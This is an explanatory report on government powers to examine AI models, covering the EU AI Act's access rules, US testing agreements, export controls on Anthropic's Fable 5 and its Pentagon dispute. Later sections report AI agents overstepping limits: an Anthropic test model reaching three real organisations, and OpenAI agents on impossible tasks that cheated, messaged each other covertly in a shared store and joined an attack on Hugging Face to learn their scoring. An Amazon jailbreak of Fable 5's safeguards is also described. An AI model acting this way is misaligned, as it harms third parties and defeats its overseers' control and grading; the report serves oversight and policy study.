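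Monteiro finds a similar gap in the critics' tolerance of police hacking. Several of them prefer it to exceptional access because it uses flaws that already exist. But police spending helps support a market that keeps those flaws secret, and the tools can leak. In 2017 someone took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-unlocking tools to police. Monteiro imagines a law that bans police from buying such tools and requires phones to have Savage's built-in access. If more flaws were repaired as a result, people might be safer overall, and anyone reasoning from security alone would have to call the law a gain for privacy. He admits that nobody could calculate the balance reliably, but argues that it should not settle the matter anyway.

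The third case is Apple's plan, announced in 2021 and later abandoned, to compare photos on people's devices with known images of child sexual abuse before the photos were uploaded to iCloud. Apple would review an account only after about 30 matches. Several researchers who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* criticized the plan, but they did not claim that it was less secure than scanning photos on a company's servers, which many services already did. They objected most strongly to constantly searching everyone's devices without suspicion.

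A defender of the security argument could reply that this too is a fear about security, since a later government might make Apple search for political material. That explains part of the objection, but not why people might still object if the search could never be extended. Monteiro suggests that the device's place in private life and the lack of any suspicion both matter, but does not offer a full account of privacy to replace the one he criticises.

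In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require messaging services to keep the ability to decrypt their users' messages. The court relied heavily on the danger this requirement posed to all users, and one commentator quoted by Monteiro thinks its reasoning may leave room for a method of access that does not weaken everyone's security.

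## The European Union's power to examine AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to order companies to open their general-purpose AI models to examination, and to fine those that refuse. This gives officials access to a developer's own product, whereas the disputes over telephones, phones' contents and messages were about what customers had said or stored. No law described so far gives a government a more explicit power over AI developers. The power to examine models comes from Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exercises it.

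Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. These are the most powerful models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them.

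### From a request for information to a fine

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that informal "technical compliance dialogues" are its first choice and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer is obeying the Act. According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If officials doubted that Tarn had tested its chatbot model Plover properly, they could ask for every test report, but they would see only what Tarn chose to send.

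The European Commission's *Article 92* allows officials to test the model themselves in two cases. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient to judge whether the company was complying. It may also investigate a systemic risk, without sending a request first. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can start such an investigation. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

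The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Tarn about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to Plover. The Commission requests access through a decision that states its reasons, the deadline and the fine Tarn risks by refusing. The AI Office's staff or independent experts appointed by the Commission then evaluate the model. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can require Tarn to reduce the risk, restrict Plover's availability in Europe or withdraw it.

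The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the limit above a turnover of €500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A very rich company might pay that to protect a secret, but losing the European market would be harder to accept.

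Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials search a laboratory. Mondaq reports that Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people, but only in cases about AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model.

### The kinds of access the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, contains the detailed rules and names six kinds of access.

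| Kind of access | What officials could do with Plover |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send it questions automatically and study the answers |
| Internal access | Probably use versions or tools open only to staff, though the regulation does not define the term |
| Source code | Read the programs behind it |
| Model weights | Study its inner workings or retrain it |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the machines that run it |
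| System state | See and change its internal values while it answers |

The list is open-ended, and under the regulation officials may also receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* recommended something close to this in 2024.

Each decision must specify the technical means of access, the parts of the model to be examined and the conditions. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who only wanted to measure Plover's error rate might be limited to an interface. The decision can also set a minimum speed and number of answers, so Tarn could not obstruct the testers with a connection that handles only ten questions an hour.

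Officials may order the company to disable any logging that could record what they do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise Tarn could read the testers' questions, work out what they suspected and train Plover to answer those questions well. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission require companies to "disable and remove" such logging. The final text keeps only "disable". Both versions include access to weights.

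Disabling the logs weakens security, as Vodafone Greece found when it had no auditing tools. If a hacker took over the Commission's connection to Tarn while the logs were off, Tarn might not notice. The regulation also does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own log.

### Confidentiality

An outside expert who examines Plover this month could be working for one of Tarn's competitors next month. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must therefore consider shared ownership, shared staff, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests and promise confidentiality, and they must maintain security procedures for as long as they serve. Tarn can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

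Article 78 of the Act protects what officials collect. They may request only strictly necessary data, must guard it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The regulation applies the same duties to the experts.

If the case could lead to a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days (14 in the draft) for a reply of up to 50 pages. To defend itself, the company may need to see the evidence, which could include another firm's secrets. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted file, and the Commission can require them to read it on its premises. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside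 advisers.

### Models still in research

Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of these models, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* prints beside the article, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. So while Tarn is still training and testing Heron, the Commission cannot use Article 92 to demand access to it. Some news reports have described a wider power. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release.

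The definition of a "provider", the kind of company that must grant access, would also exclude a laboratory that did only research. A provider of a model is a company that develops it and puts it on the market, or puts an AI system into service.

This protection ends when Tarn starts selling Heron in Europe. The Commission can then ask for access to Heron and for records of how Tarn tested it before release. New experiments on Plover would not restore the protection, because Plover is already on the market. The early version of Heron that Tarn's programmers use every day is harder to classify, because the definitions do not settle whether such use counts as research and development. Tarn could call it development, since the programmers are building AI, but officials could reply that a tool in daily use has gone beyond research.

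Two other rules may explain the reports of evaluation before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials could learn that Heron existed long before customers did. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. Neither rule lets officials test a model that is still in research.

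The limits became a practical problem in summer 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude was meant to be working in a simulation, but a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner had connected it to the real internet.

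Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the legal dispute that followed. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, answered that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

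Scannell's reading fits the definitions better. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it to others, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. But the Commission has another argument that does not depend on whether the agents were on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in Europe, and Article 55 requires such companies to assess and reduce the risks from their models' development as well as their use. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the case said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument could justify questions about the tests, and perhaps a fine, but it gives much weaker support for an order to open an unreleased model to examination.

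The twelve researchers' notebook is even further outside the law's scope, because it describes a method and contains no model. Officials could ask about the method once Tarn had used it in a product, if they knew about it by then. A whistleblower might tell them. Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

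### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used its powers within a month, though accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says the requests went out on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already received requests, so the later date cannot be right for the first ones. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says she wrote about the enforcement effort over the weekend before 1 September (29 and 30 August).

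More than 30 companies received requests, in two groups. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, which does not fit her figures.

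Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the safety questions covered three subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The AI Office's other two subjects were how outside experts test the models and how companies monitor them after release. It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Those in the copyright group had to explain how they comply with copyright law and provide summaries of their training data.

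The AI Office headed these letters "Simple request for information". Ignoring one could still bring the maximum fine, according to Mondaq.

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the questions had been sent the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's sources say October. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The companies have a legal duty to answer completely, but they cannot report incidents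 they have not noticed.

KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information so far. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this had not changed two days later.

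### The examiners and the access they have obtained

About three dozen people do the AI Office's safety work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. Days later, a Commission official said the AI safety team had 38 of the office's 145 staff, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. About ten companies make the most advanced models, so the office has fewer than four safety specialists for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

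By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any decision ordering access to a model under Article 92, and European officials had obtained access by negotiation instead. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, before the power took effect, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. By September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* quotes a Commission spokesman crediting "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models.

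The prospect of an order may have made these talks easier. Virkkunen had pointed out that access would become mandatory in August "where necessary", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But OpenAI made its offer three months before any order was possible, so companies may have other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting good relations with European governments.

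### Safety checks and the risk to model weights

Outsiders often cannot check a developer's safety claims from what it publishes. Suppose the developer Tarn reports that its model Plover failed 95 of 100 hacking tests. Readers cannot tell whether the testers gave Plover five minutes per task or five days, or whether they tested the version that customers use. Officials with access could repeat the tests with more time and better tools. They could also look for dangers that Tarn had no commercial reason to investigate. In October, the Scientific Panel's experts were worried about the industry's security and feared that many incidents were going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

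Access cannot settle every disagreement about safety. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Officials might repeat Tarn's hacking tests, get the same result and still disagree that five successes in a hundred are acceptable. She proposes publicly classifying these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but the regulator would not dictate them. Hungary has suggested stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which might let officials see staff make such decisions.

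The strongest objection is that copying Plover's weights to a computer in Brussels would give hackers a second place to steal them from. Even a laboratory with excellent security would then depend on the Commission's security being just as good. The Salt Typhoon hackers had already targeted systems that serve government investigators. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to models, the spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

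The regulation's safeguards protect better against dishonest or careless people than against hackers. The rules on conflicts of interest reduce the chance that an expert will pass Tarn's secrets to a competitor, and the rules on case files limit what other companies can learn. The only safeguard against a foreign intelligence service is a general duty to maintain security. The regulation sets no technical standard and does not say where the weights must stay, so the Commission would have to settle both points in each access decision.

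The EU could avoid much of the danger by having officials work on Tarn's machines and take away only their results. The regulation allows access to weights but does not require anyone to copy them. Officials would then need some way to check that Tarn was running the real Plover, and confidential computing might provide one. The results would need protection too, because a report on how to make Plover break into a network would be useful even to criminals who had never seen the weights.

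Article 92 improves on key escrow because access can end: officials who finish an evaluation must delete the data they no longer need. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it used them only to send questions to models on the companies' machines, an intruder would find test results and perhaps working connections to the models. If it loaded several companies' weights onto them, it would create the kind of concentrated target that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about.

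## The United States: from reporting duties to pre-release access

Congress has never passed a law like Article 92, so no American agency can order a developer to open its model just to check its safety. Officials have still tested dozens of models. They began by requiring reports in 2023 and later signed agreements with the companies. They also kept older powers over exports and military purchasing, and used them twice against one developer in 2026.

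### Reports under the Defense Production Act

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. A company had to report if it used, or planned to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would take about four months to do that many.

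A company above the threshold had to describe its training plans, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Other parts of the order dealt with large computing clusters and cloud companies. Tarn would have had to report Heron while training it, along with the test in which the early version helped someone break into a network. Officials would have received Tarn's account of the test but not the model.

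In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could do so without Congress because the reporting duty had never been passed into law.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Pre-release access, which lets a government test a model before the public can use it, developed separately from the reports and continued after they ended. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued its testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones, according to NIST's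 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks the public version of Plover for a tool to break into a bank, Plover will probably refuse, and the tester will not learn whether it could have written one. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or finding a way around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

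These agreements go further than European law in one respect. The European Commission cannot use Article 92 on a model that is still in research, whereas Tarn could submit Heron to CAISI at any stage. But Tarn would decide when to do this, if at all. NIST did not say whether evaluators receive weights or only send questions, and it mentioned no right to see a company's internal test reports.

### Executive Order 14409

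The White House tried to turn this practice into a system in the spring of 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*). The draft order had given the government 90 days with a model before release. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

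The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order in full. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30-day period comes before those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

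This arrangement is voluntary, as was the NSA's request in the 1980s that cryptographers send in their papers. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order still creates a substantial system for reviewing models, which a later president or Congress could presumably make compulsory.

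The public cannot judge how the testing framework works. The administration finished it in August and arranged to discuss it with companies, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

The ban on compulsory licensing also applies only to the part of the order about testing models. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

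### The directive on Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems (classifiers) that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

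At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

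The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

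Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the ban lifted. A senior administration official, however, told reporters that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

On 26 June the government let certain American organisations have Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent his letter, and agreed that both were extraordinarily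 strong.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department inform a company privately that it needs a licence, if its goods might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such "is informed" letters to firms selling chip equipment to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

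Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. In 1977 Joseph Meyer thought that a lecture to foreigners might be an export. The 2026 directive depended on a chatbot's answer being one too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this quite a stretch, because someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Three published Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

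The government's best argument is that access slowly gives away the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program inside the country as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

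It is also hard to explain why a rule about military intelligence in a few countries should apply to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that fears about foreign spies' interest in these models had a factual basis, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented. On 18 June members of the House asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued five days later. The government has since withdrawn the restrictions, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

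### How voluntary the access is

The government's stated concern was a jailbreak, and Anthropic had cooperated with testing for nearly two years, so the directive did not punish a refusal to allow testing. Several companies had agreed to tests before anyone had used export law in this way. They probably had their own reasons, since government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies do not.

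Still, a developer deciding in July 2026 whether to offer the government its 30 days knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a worldwide product in an afternoon. CAISI is part of that department, so the secretary who oversaw the testers had also signed the letter. The controls ended with promises of more access. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting them after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic promised expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. It described these promises as partly a continuation of existing work, and outsiders cannot tell how many it would have made anyway.

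Other companies appeared to take notice. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No published order required this restriction, which the developer called a short-term step.

A company can therefore lawfully refuse, but it cannot know what will happen if it does. A clear compulsory power might leave a developer freer than a voluntary scheme backed by an open-ended threat. Article 92 is compulsory, but Tarn would find it easier to predict because the European Commission must state its reasons, set a deadline and name the maximum fine, and Tarn could challenge the decision in court. In his letter, Lutnick cited a legal basis but did not identify the jailbreak that prompted it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,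 provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some people suspected that the directive had little to do with jailbreaks. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use", but Anthropic would not. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, responded on 27 February by telling every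 federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barring defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

They also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term that two statutes define differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict less than the headlines suggested.

| | California case | Washington case |
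|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". She held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary. She also found that officials had wanted to punish the company publicly for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no sound reason to expect sabotage. Formosa Deportiva quotes this passage in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

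The Washington appeals court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to manage its AI suppliers during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would do so again and disable something the military needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions,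 and it rejected the free-speech claim.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision still stands.

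On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

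Seventeen former security officials signed a brief supporting Anthropic's request. They argued that the Pentagon had chosen its conclusion in advance, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before making the formal finding. They also warned that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The signatories came from administrations of both parties, though the five MeriTalk names held their posts under Democratic presidents.

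This dispute was about what a customer could do with a product and did not involve inspectors, so it is only indirect evidence about access. But people who distrust government access often fear that officials will use control over a developer for purposes unrelated to safety, and here a federal judge found, after examining the government's own record, that officials had done so. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but that the other statute did not require a bad motive. If that reading survives, the government can lawfully exclude a developer for having safeguards, even if the developer has shown government evaluators exactly how they work.

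### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case for access rests on incidents that outsiders cannot understand from what a company publishes. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The specified flaw cannot be exploited in perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their answers.

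These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three had no legal authority but were invited by OpenAI, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on the questions and dates.

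Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a 30-day pre-release access window would never have applied to it. CAISI's agreements could have covered the model if OpenAI had offered it for testing.

### What METR's investigators could see

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that the selection was too narrow, and OpenAI asked them back twice. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the agents reasoned before acting, and a copy of the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. No government is publicly known to have had comparable access at the time.

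The investigators then tested whether any transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found enough of these transcripts to estimate that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. An inspector with two overlapping sets of records can use this method to check one against the other, though here both sets came from OpenAI. Agents had also gained control of the system holding the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, so the investigators could not rule out that some messages had been altered or deleted. A duty to preserve evidence after an incident would have helped here.

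Much lay outside the agreement:

- They could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.
- They did not cover the agents' use of message boards in training since May, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

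The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the attackers. They made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' account of events, and may have misled the investigators without anyone noticing.

Under its right to redact the report, OpenAI limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators wrote that they had disclosed in the report any other redaction important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing choices were affected by concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An inspector with a legal right to return would not have had to consider whether companies would extend further invitations.

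OpenAI published its own account the same day (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues had not seen it and did not check its claims. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and it has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at several developers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted compulsory investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the American board that investigates air crashes.

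### Who could have compelled OpenAI

Federal prosecutors investigating a crime, such as breaking into computers, can obtain a company's records with a subpoena or a search warrant. These powers are better suited to finding a culprit than to studying why 700 agents joined an attack. The European Commission could and did ask questions. California's SB 53 did not require developers to report the break-in.

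On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and a judge will settle disputes about what OpenAI must produce. OpenAI could not limit the lawyers to seven questions, as it did with METR. But a lawsuit is slow and comes after the harm, and the judge may seal much of the evidence to protect trade secrets.

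### State law and the federal bills

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as Biden's order, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state the summaries and incident reports described earlier. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not let officials test a model. The state would be most likely to learn of the notebook from a whistleblower among Tarn's twelve researchers.

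Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stricter requirements in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and make developers above the same threshold take part. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data, weights and details of how it trained the model. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The European fine is capped, but this one would ruin a laboratory with Tarn's budget within months.

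The bill would therefore give officials the weights, which CAISI's agreements do not guarantee and Biden's order did not require. The Energy Department could end up holding several companies' weights at once, which is the danger that critics of Article 92 fear. Because the ban applies to deployment, it might not cover a research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack for as long as the developer kept it in testing, although the duty to supply information could still apply.

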